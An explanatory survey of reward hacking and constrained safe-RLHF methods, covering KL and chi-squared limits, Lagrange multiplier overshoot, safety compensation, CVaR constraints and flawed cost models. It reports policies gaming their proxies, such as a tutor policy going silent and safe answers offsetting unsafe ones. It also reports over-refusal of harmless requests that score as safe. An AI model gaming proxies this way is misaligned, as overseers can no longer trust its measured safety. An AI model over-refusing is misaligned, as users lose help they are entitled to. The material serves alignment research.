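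Light-tailed errors alone don't make a proxy safe to optimize. Kwa and colleagues proved that true value keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and if true value has no upper limit. Yet the gold score fell in experiments by Gao and colleagues, probably because errors and quality are related. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, so selecting ever harder on the proxy brings no gain.

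### A copy of a trusted policy

All these bounds assume that the reference policy is safe. In RLHF, the reference policy is usually a model that imitates people, and an imitator may do things those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple example. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time because its data don't rule that action out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

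The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts that the people will maximize reward. Both fit all data from before the event equally well. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the original's. An optimized policy can wait for the event and then maximize reward as the twin predicts, which adds about 14 nats to its total divergence from the imitator, however long it then runs.

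More training data barely helps. It makes the next unprecedented event more complex to describe, and so harder to exploit, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained a policy to play a teacher chatting with a student, and rewarded positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy. They held the KL divergence for the whole episode to 10 or 20 nats. In both cases the policy learned to stay silent much of the time, because the student often answered with silence, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came from switching to silence, and little came from staying silent. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons,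 and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

In longer episodes with the same total budget, silent replies were at least as common, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore track the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a simple behavior to which the imitator assigns some probability. It doesn't confirm the theorem's more worrying assumption, that the best ways to maximize reward are simple.

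The paper also proposes a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of the hypotheses is correct, this probability is never higher than the people's own, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. The probabilities may sum to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at scale. PEPO, the pessimistic version of DPO, also takes a minimum over several policies, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that they cover the relevant hypotheses. Even with a perfect imitator, the KL limit would protect only weakly against harms that people rarely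 cause, and fully only against those they never cause.

### Small divergence from a mediocre policy

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that DPO and several related methods can fail even when divergence from the reference policy is small. These include χPO, which uses a chi-squared term. In the paper's example, the reference policy chooses evenly among three answers. The preference data cover the best answer well but include only one comparison involving a bad answer. People's choices are partly random, so the bad answer may win that comparison by luck, and training then makes the policy much more likely to choose it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy has at least a 9.9% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available one. This chance doesn't shrink as the data set grows, as long as the bad answer still appears in only one comparison.

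The result doesn't contradict the bounds on rare harm. A reference policy that gives the bad answer a third of the time isn't safe, and even a cap of w ≤ 3 would let the trained policy give that answer every time. χPO's guarantee also assumes that the preference data come from the reference policy, an assumption the failure case violates.

The second proof in the paper is more troubling because it starts from the best available policy and still shows a loss of more than 0.1, with the same minimum probability. This result is also consistent with the chi-squared bound. If rewards under the reference policy have a variance of 0.25, a divergence of only 0.04 allows a loss of 0.1. Staying close to the reference policy protects well against rare disasters but does little to prevent a modest decline in ordinary quality.

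### Limiting which situations the policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses these weaknesses by changing both what the limit measures and how. It assumes that the proxy reward has correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, but lets the two rewards differ in any way elsewhere. It then limits the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the learned and reference policies, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

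The difference matters in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy when the researchers compared single actions. But the small changes added up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. A limit on occupancy directly restricts this kind of shift.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the worst case exactly. Scale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the policy gains g on the proxy, the true gain is at least

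rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a looser bound, but both bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √((1 − r²)χ²). The largest possible proxy gain at a given divergence is √χ². With a correlation of 0.9, the policy must achieve at least 44% of that maximum before the bound guarantees any improvement. With a correlation of 0.4, the value Liu and colleagues used for a chatbot, it must achieve 92%.

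A proxy can correlate highly with the true reward and still miss a rare disaster. If the true reward has a standard deviation of one, and the proxy misses only a one-in-a-million event that lowers the reward by 100 points, the correlation is still 0.995. The bound accounts for this. At a χ² of 1, the event's probability can rise to 0.1%, for an average loss of 0.1 points, and the penalty term for r = 0.995 is also about 0.1.

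In the insulin simulation, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Optimizing the proxy without any limit lowered it to −599 thousand. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the reference policy, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand. A KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well, at −48.9 thousand, so most of the benefit came from measuring occupancy instead of actions. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, measuring occupancy is equivalent to measuring actions, and the gain from chi-squared was small. The true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty.

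Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which developers could not do in practice. The method also has to estimate w with a second neural network, trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, and the policy still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the network more reduced these visits. In two of the environments the network detected none, which Liu and colleagues suggest may mean that it missed rare events. An occupancy limit therefore also depends on a learned estimate, which has the least data about the states the limit is supposed to rule out. The bound on the estimate's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

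### Training without a KL penalty

Developers often train reasoning models and agents with little or no KL penalty, as in the recipes Lambert describes. This is less risky for the task itself when a program can verify the reward, but a check that code passes its tests does not measure whether the code does harm. If the training also includes a learned harm score, little or nothing keeps the policy near the answers on which that score was accurate.

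PPO and GRPO restrict the size of each update but not the total change. If every update could raise an event's probability by at most 20%, 76 updates would be enough to raise it from one in a million to near certainty. Sampling partly limits the change, because on-policy training can reinforce only answers that the policy produces. At the reference policy's rate, a one-in-a-million event would probably not appear in 100,000 samples but would appear about ten times in 10 million.

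Dropping the KL penalty removes protection against gibberish and other extremely improbable exploits. The loss of provable protection against rare but plausible harms is much smaller, because a KL limit constrains those harms only weakly. A developer who wants a guarantee against them could instead keep a trusted model and use the proxy only to choose among a small number of its drafts.

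## Lagrangian constraints and what a policy can trade against them

A developer can limit the harm a policy does, as scored by a cost function, instead of limiting how far the policy moves from a trusted one. Even if the cost function scores every answer correctly, the policy may do more harm than the developer intended, either because training fails to enforce the limit or because the limit applies to the wrong quantity.

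The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each step and a discount factor. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost function and a limit d, the task is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

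where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the average total reward and the average total cost of policy π, both discounted. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, they are simply the average reward and average cost of its answers.

The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is an adjustable weight that is never negative. Training looks for the policy with the highest L when λ takes its least favorable value. If a policy breaks the limit, a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes. If it meets the limit, the least favorable λ leaves L no lower than the policy's reward. Training therefore alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy on the combined score r − λc, and the second changes the multiplier to

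λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it with room to spare.

A policy trained to maximize r − λc gains from choosing an answer whose harm score c is one unit higher whenever that answer adds more than λ to the reward r. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives how the best policy changes with λ under a KL penalty of weight β. As λ rises, the average harm score falls at a rate equal to the variance of the score among answers to the same prompt, divided by β. If λ is below its optimal value, the policy exceeds the harm limit, and if λ is above it, the policy gives up helpfulness to be safer than required. Because the average harm score never rises with λ, a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the optimal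 value.

### A multiplier that overshoots

Most training runs adjust λ and the policy together, which is harder. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a problem that has only two answers. Answer A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and answer B has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. If the policy chooses A with probability p, its average cost is p − 0.3, so a limit of zero allows A at most 30% of the time. The reference policy chooses A exactly 30% of the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05. The best policy is therefore the reference policy itself. The optimal multiplier is 1, because switching from B to A adds one unit of reward and one unit of cost.

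Let u be the log-odds of A minus its log-odds under the reference policy. With a step size of 0.6 for both updates, each step computes

u ← u + 0.6(1 − λ − 0.05u) and λ ← max(0, λ + 0.6(p − 0.3))

from the current values. Starting at the reference policy with λ = 0 gives the following run.

| Step | Probability of A | Average cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
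| 6 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.98 |
| 12 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 0.01 | −0.29 | 1.12 |
| 27 | 0.07 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The multiplier λ passes its correct value at step 6, but the policy is still far over the limit, so λ keeps rising to more than twice that value. This drives the policy almost entirely to B. λ takes another 15 steps to fall back to zero, and then the cycle starts again. The delay occurs because λ is a running total of past violations, so it stays high for some time after they stop.

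### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2023. They first required every possible answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they relaxed the requirement to a limit on the average cost, E[c] + m ≤ 0, where m is the safety margin. Many later methods make the same relaxation, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives the same reason for it.

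Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps λ positive:

log λ ← log λ + αλ(E[c] + m).

Here α is a step size, and a moving average of recent cost scores approximates E[c]. The policy trains on (r − λc)/(1 + λ), where dividing by 1 + λ keeps the objective on a similar scale as λ changes. A KL penalty limits the policy's drift.

The team ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. In each round they collected new human judgments and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers and raised the margin from 0 to 3. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, or expected win rates of about 89%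 and 80% against the original. The new data and the harm-provoking prompts presumably account for part of this improvement, so it doesn't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

A separate test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier would lead to the same best policy. In practice, a multiplier has an advantage because training finds the weight and can change it along the way.

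### The average policy and the final one

The standard theory of these alternating updates guarantees good results only for the average of all the policies produced during training. In the two-answer problem, the policies from step 0 to step 29 choose A 28% of the time on average, which meets the limit. But 11 of those 30 policies break it, and a developer who stopped at step 6 would deploy one that chooses A 82% of the time. To get the average behavior, the developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each conversation, because averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their behavior.

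Smaller steps don't always solve this. Li and colleagues describe a game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is at zero, but each simultaneous gradient step of size α multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²). With steps of 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in a thousand steps. A KL penalty helps by pulling the policy toward the reference, but nothing similar acts on the multiplier.

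Their remedy, an optimistic update, extrapolates from the latest change in the gradient. If gₜ is the multiplier's gradient at step t, the update uses 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of gₜ. The full method also predicts the next policy before updating it. In the two-answer problem, this version converges to the right policy. Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges when each update is exact. They also prove that with neural networks it ends up near the best policy, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

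They also tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety limit, while the ordinary one became less safe by the end. However, they chose large steps to make ordinary training unstable. Their policy learning rate was five times that of Safe RLHF, and their multiplier step size was at least 12 times as large. The experiment supports the method for unstable runs but doesn't show that well-tuned runs need it.

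### PID control

Engineers who design controllers have long dealt with this kind of overshoot. In their terms, the ordinary multiplier uses integral control, because it adds up past errors. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) applies proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control instead. With δ = J_C(π) − d as the current violation, the multiplier becomes

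λ = K_P δ + K_I × (sum of past δ) + K_D × (rate of change of δ),

or zero if this is negative. The first term responds to the current violation right away, and the last one responds to its trend. The three constants set the strength of each term.

The experiments used Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. Adding a proportional term (K_P = 1) to an integral term (K_I = 0.01) damped the oscillations for a four-legged robot at all four cost limits tested. The proportional term also made the results less sensitive to K_I in every task studied, and achieved combinations of high reward and fairly low cost that the ordinary method did not.

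Apart from the floor at zero, the optimistic multiplier update is integral and proportional control with equal constants, because its steps add up to the sum of all past violations plus the latest violation a second time.

PID control gives the developer more constants to tune, and the integral, a running total of violations, can still grow too large. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that this usually happens when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the running total with a weighted average that gradually discounts old violations. This limits the overshoot but can leave a permanent violation. Once training settles, the weighted average equals the current violation δ, so the multiplier is λ = (K_P + K_I)δ. If the constraint needs a multiplier of 1 and the two constants sum to 10, the policy must stay 0.1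 over the limit. An ordinary running total avoids this because it can stay positive after the violation has reached zero.

### A limit of zero

Some harms are serious enough that developers want none at all. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which instead solves a small constrained problem at each update, in Safety Gym. When the limit on average cost per episode was 0.5, both methods settled at about 0.5, but when it was zero, they kept violating it even after training had converged.

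In these tasks a violation has a positive cost and everything else has zero cost, so limiting the average cost to zero would rule out violations. But the average can't go below zero, so under that limit the multiplier could never fall. The cost signal also becomes rarer as the policy improves. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers were a violation, only about 1.3% of batches of 128 answers would contain one, and updates from the other batches would depend on reward alone.

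He et al. tried setting the cost limit below zero. With a limit of −1, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its performance, because it responds to an impossible limit by reducing cost and ignoring reward. The negative limit made no difference to PPO with a multiplier. They then added a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard. PPO with a multiplier came close to zero violations and still performed well. CPO reached zero violations quickly but again lost performance.

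Their final method searches for an extra cost function automatically. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters. The search keeps the 10% of candidates whose trained robots cause the fewest actual violations, then varies them at random. The resulting cost function brought measured violations to zero in all the environments tested, with performance comparable to the original methods. The search took seven rounds of 50 candidates, each trained with two methods, or about 700 training runs. These runs needed a simulator that counted violations correctly, and they caused violations that a developer could accept in simulation but not with real users.

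### A fixed penalty

A developer can also avoid the multiplier's swings by not adjusting it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

J_R(π) − λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0)

with a constant λ. The penalty applies only above the limit, so the policy gains nothing by reducing its average cost further. This differs from a fixed weight on all harm, which keeps rewarding extra safety after the limit is met.

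The guarantee takes two steps. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes this objective and π* the best policy that meets the limit. Since π* pays no penalty,

J_R(π̂) − λ max(J_C(π̂) − d, 0) ≥ J_R(π*).

Therefore π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*, and

max(J_C(π̂) − d, 0) ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*))/λ.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the right-hand side is at most R_max/λ, so a weight λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the violation to ε or less. The paper's theorem gives the same weight for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the difference in reward can then be twice as large, so this argument gives a weight of 2R_max/ε.

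These weights can be very large. If rewards range from 0 to 10, keeping the violation below 0.01 requires a weight of 1,000. A small change in average cost near the limit would then switch a huge penalty on or off. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight. Their cost model is a classifier that scores harm from 0 to 1, and with a weight of 10, the formula would allow a violation of 1, the full range of those scores.

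The formula gives the worst case, however. If some policy meets the limit with room to spare, any weight above the optimal multiplier eliminates the violation at the exact optimum. In the two-answer problem, a weight slightly above 1 is enough. Developers don't know the optimal multiplier in advance, and neural network training may not reach the exact optimum, so neither argument provides a guarantee for the trained model.

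Pandit and colleagues state that the penalty still limits average harm, not the harm of each answer. Their scoring scale makes this less dangerous than in Safe RLHF. Their scores can't be negative, so an average of at most 0.05 means at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or higher. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so a limit on their average doesn't guarantee a similar cap on harmful answers.

### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

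*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem safety compensation. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets an average-cost limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

If every answer had one of these two costs, up to 67% of them could be unsafe under a limit of zero. Lowering the limit to −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, would still allow 47%. To guarantee at most 1%, the limit would have to be −9.85, almost the cost of the safest answer. Optimizing for reward favors policies that use this slack. A policy can make its answers to easy prompts extremely safe with little loss of reward, which leaves room under the limit for harmful answers to prompts where they score high on helpfulness.

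To show the effect in training, Peng and colleagues chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. After further training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe. Because the team picked the prompts to create this situation, the experiment shows that compensation can happen, but not how common it is.

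Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost c with max(c, 0) before averaging. Safe answers then count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average changes from −2.5 to 2.5. During training, RePO sorts each batch by cost. For safe answers it improves only helpfulness, and for unsafe ones it also reduces cost, with weight λ. After every batch, λ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a maximum, and never falls.

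| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Imitation only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

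With Llama, Safe RLHF beat its limit of zero by almost seven points, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO did better on both models and also had a higher average helpfulness score. The fourth column uses the same cost model that guided training, so its figures may be too favorable. GPT-4o judged answers to different prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but it ranked the methods in the same order.

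RePO has weaknesses too. Since λ never falls, a few early violations can leave the policy more cautious than it needs to be. Because λ has a maximum, an unsafe answer can still improve the objective if it adds more reward than λ times its cost. And an answer that scores −0.1 on the cost model counts the same as one that scores −10, so training doesn't reward a margin against small errors in that model.

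### Limits on the worst answers

A less strict option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level 90% is the average cost of the worst 10% of answers. Limiting it to zero guarantees that at most 10% of answers are unsafe, because safe answers can offset unsafe ones only within the worst 10%. If the only possible costs are −10 and 5, at most 6.7% can be unsafe, compared with 67% under a limit of zero on the overall average.

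Value at risk alone protects less well because it ignores how bad the costs are beyond its threshold. High-confidence constraints address sampling error, a separate problem, by requiring the average cost to meet its limit with a stated probability.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim to improve the whole distribution. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new policy's answers and the reference policy's answers, then compares them at each rank. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its distribution is at least as safe everywhere, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. RAD doesn't require this directly. It requires

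∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at rank q, on a scale from 0 for the safest answer to 1 for the most harmful. The weights w(q) determine which ranks matter most, and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights cover the whole distribution evenly, and putting all the weight on the worst ranks gives a CVaR version.

The formula counts improvements but ignores ranks at which the new policy is worse. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers cost −2 and half cost 4. A new policy with costs of −22 and 10 improves the safer half by 20, which satisfies the equal-weight version with κ = 10, even though the cost of the harmful half rises from 4 to 10. The CVaR version for the worst half would reject this policy. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted cost falls by at least κ only if no weighted part of the distribution gets worse. Otherwise, they subtract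 the deterioration from κ. They report that the deterioration usually approaches zero toward the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

A 3-billion-parameter model was trained three times with each of several sets of weights. According to the cost model used in training, 93% of answers were safe with Safe RLHF, 97% with the CVaR version, 92% with equal weights and 88% with value at risk. The value-at-risk result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, as intended.

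On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, the CVaR version's answers beat Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and lost in 24.9%, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. A version whose weights rise exponentially toward the worst answers did somewhat better, winning 28.0% and losing 19.9%. It was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, while the CVaR version was less helpful. Tail limits are also noisier to estimate, because the worst 5% of a batch of 128 is only about six answers.

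### Breaking a limit and meeting the wrong one

A policy breaks its constraint if the constrained quantity exceeds its limit when the developer measures it on fresh answers from the version to be deployed. The policy at step 6 of the two-answer problem breaks its constraint, as do the Safety Gym robots with a limit of zero. Steadier control of the multiplier, a heavier penalty, a more frequent cost signal or a different checkpoint may fix the violation.

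The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met its constraint on average cost, but 23% of its answers were still unsafe. If the designers wanted few unsafe answers, average cost was a poor safety proxy even with every answer scored correctly, and the policy exploited it. A better optimizer would not fix this and could make it worse by finding ways to gain more reward from the slack that safe answers create.

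Developers can tell which problem they have by computing three figures on the same fresh sample: the average cost, the share of answers with a cost above zero, and the average cost of the worst 1% of answers. They need to improve the training if the average cost is over its limit, and change the constraint if only the other two figures are bad.

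## Learned cost models and the errors a policy can use

The policy can do more harm than the limit allows because the learned cost model scores some answers incorrectly. This can happen even when training enforces the limit and the limit applies to the right quantity, such as the share of harmful answers.

The cost model in Safe RLHF is a language model with 7 billion parameters and a final layer that outputs a single number. Dai and colleagues trained it on the crowdworkers' harm rankings of paired answers and on their safety labels. Let C(y) be the model's score for answer y, and let a be the more harmful answer in a pair and b the less harmful one. The loss on the pair is

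−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a C(a)) − log σ(s_b C(b)),

where s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the comparison loss of an ordinary reward model, and it falls as a's score rises above b's. The other two terms fall as harmful answers move above zero and safe ones move below it. Each label therefore acts like a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the line between safe and harmful.

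Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so without labels, zero would have no special meaning and nobody could tell whether a policy met its limit. A model trained only on labels is an ordinary safety classifier. When Dai and colleagues trained a policy against the raw output of such a classifier, harmlessness improved much less than with a cost model trained on both comparisons and labels.

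On held-out data, a cost model trained on all three rounds of judgments identified the more harmful of two answers 70% of the time and correctly classified answers as safe or harmful 86% of the time. Some of this error was unavoidable, since the crowdworkers agreed about safety only 67% of the time.

### Five answers, ten comparisons

Pandit and colleagues, whose method CS-RLHF uses a fixed penalty, argue that the comparison term can cause a safe answer to be scored as unsafe. Annotators who rank k answers to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. If one safe answer is slightly more harmful than another, every comparison between them raises the more harmful answer's score.

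In their example, the safest answer has a fixed score of −0.9. Another safe answer has a score of x, and annotators rank it as the more harmful one in all N comparisons. If its label appears K times, the part of the loss that depends on x is

−N log σ(x + 0.9) − K log σ(−x).

This is lowest where the two terms pull equally hard, which happens when

K σ(x) = N / (1 + exp(x + 0.9)).

With N = 10 and K = 5, the solution is x = 0.12. The model then scores an answer as harmful although it is labeled safe.

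The result depends on how often the loss counts each label. Dai and colleagues' formula includes both labels in every pair, so five answers produce ten comparisons and 20 label terms. With this formula, the safe answer's label in the example appears ten times, once for each of its comparisons, and x falls to −0.45.

| Answers per prompt | Comparisons | Score x, one label per answer | Score x, labels repeated in every pair |
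|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.31 | −0.45 |

Safe RLHF collected three to six answers per prompt, so the number of answers in the example is realistic, but the paper's loss as written doesn't produce the error. The example also fixes the safest answer's score at −0.9. If that score could fall too, the model could satisfy every comparison and still keep both answers below zero. The error is a risk for developers who store each label once or give comparisons extra weight. Even with repeated labels, the comparisons move the score of the more harmful of two safe answers closer to zero, where a small error can push it above zero.

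### Scores that follow the wording

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The harmless answer is that the lock can't be picked without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this answer 0.80 (unsafe), and the CS-RLHF classifier scored it 0.05 (safe). In another example, the response to a request for help in getting sensitive government data is a refusal that describes the idea as dangerous and unethical. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this refusal 0.70 (unsafe), and the CS-RLHF classifier scored it 0.35 (safe).

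Safe RLHF's scores have no upper limit and a cutoff of 0, while CS-RLHF's scores run from 0 to 1 with a cutoff of 0.5. The logistic function converts Safe RLHF's score of 0.80 to a probability of 69%, so the Safe RLHF model was wrong about the lock-picking answer but not very confident.

The CS-RLHF classifier learned from 2,500 prompt-answer pairs, each labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. The team deliberately included safe answers that contain sensitive terms, such as lessons on ethical hacking. They labeled an answer unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose.

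A broader test used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless requests containing alarming words with harmful ones. Responses earn credit for answering the harmless requests and refusing the harmful ones. The Safe RLHF policy's responses scored 0.89 when judged by humans, 0.91 when judged by the CS-RLHF classifier and 0.07 when judged by the Safe RLHF cost model. The cost model accepted only 14 correct refusals, while the human judges accepted 179, so it seems to have flagged nearly everything.

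The team also had both models score answers to 1,000 prompts from its own test set, and human experts checked the answers that each model rated safe.

| Policy that wrote the answers | Cost model | Rated safe | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
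| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 |

The Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 safe answers from its own policy. This is surprising, because training should have taught that policy to score well on such a model. In the RePO experiments, a Safe RLHF policy passed its cost model on about 91% of answers. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but it is so large that the comparison between the two models was probably unfair.

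The last column matters most when a policy is optimized against the proxy, because it counts the harmful answers that the proxy approves. Among the Safe RLHF policy's 1,000 answers, the CS-RLHF classifier approved 72 unsafe ones and the Safe RLHF cost model approved eight. At most 286 of the 1,000 were unsafe, so the classifier missed at least a quarter of the unsafe answers. It missed at least 35% of the unsafe answers from the policy trained against it. Selecting for answers that the classifier approves would raise its miss rate, but both figures are minimums, so they don't prove that training did so.

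### How a wrong score changes the policy

A cost model that reacts to wording scores harmless answers too high if they contain the expected warning signs and harmful answers too low if they lack them. Optimization amplifies both errors, just as it amplifies a reward model's errors. With the multiplier and KL weight at the start of Safe RLHF's first round, a cost error of 0.8 changes an answer's probability under the exactly optimal policy by a factor of about 3,000.

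If the cost model overestimates harm, the policy stops giving useful answers. It may avoid whole subjects, such as medicines or computer security, because the model scores their vocabulary as harmful. A model that scores refusals as harmful when they mention the danger would also teach the policy to refuse without explaining why. Users notice these failures and complain.

If the cost model scores a harmful answer too low, the policy gives that answer more often while its measured cost stays within the limit. Developers discover the increase only through a separate judgment, such as new human labels.

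These errors also affect other answers through the multiplier. False alarms raise the average measured cost, which raises the multiplier and makes the policy more cautious on every subject. Missed harm lowers the average, which lowers the multiplier when it should rise.

### Refusal that satisfies the proxy

A policy over-refuses when it declines harmless requests because refusing scores as safe. It meets the harm limit but doesn't serve the limit's purpose, which is to make useful answers safe.

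In 2025, Pandit and colleagues fixed the weight on harm at 30. Every answer they plotted scored as safe, even those to prompts designed to break the safeguards, but many scored low on helpfulness. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 preserved more helpfulness but left many unsafe answers to those prompts.

Across models, more refusals don't reliably mean less harm. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models on OR-Bench, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless requests, and this rate had a correlation of −0.03 with the rate of complying with harmful ones. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Airavata, which refused the most harmless requests, still complied with 11.7%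 of harmful ones, while several other models complied with almost none.

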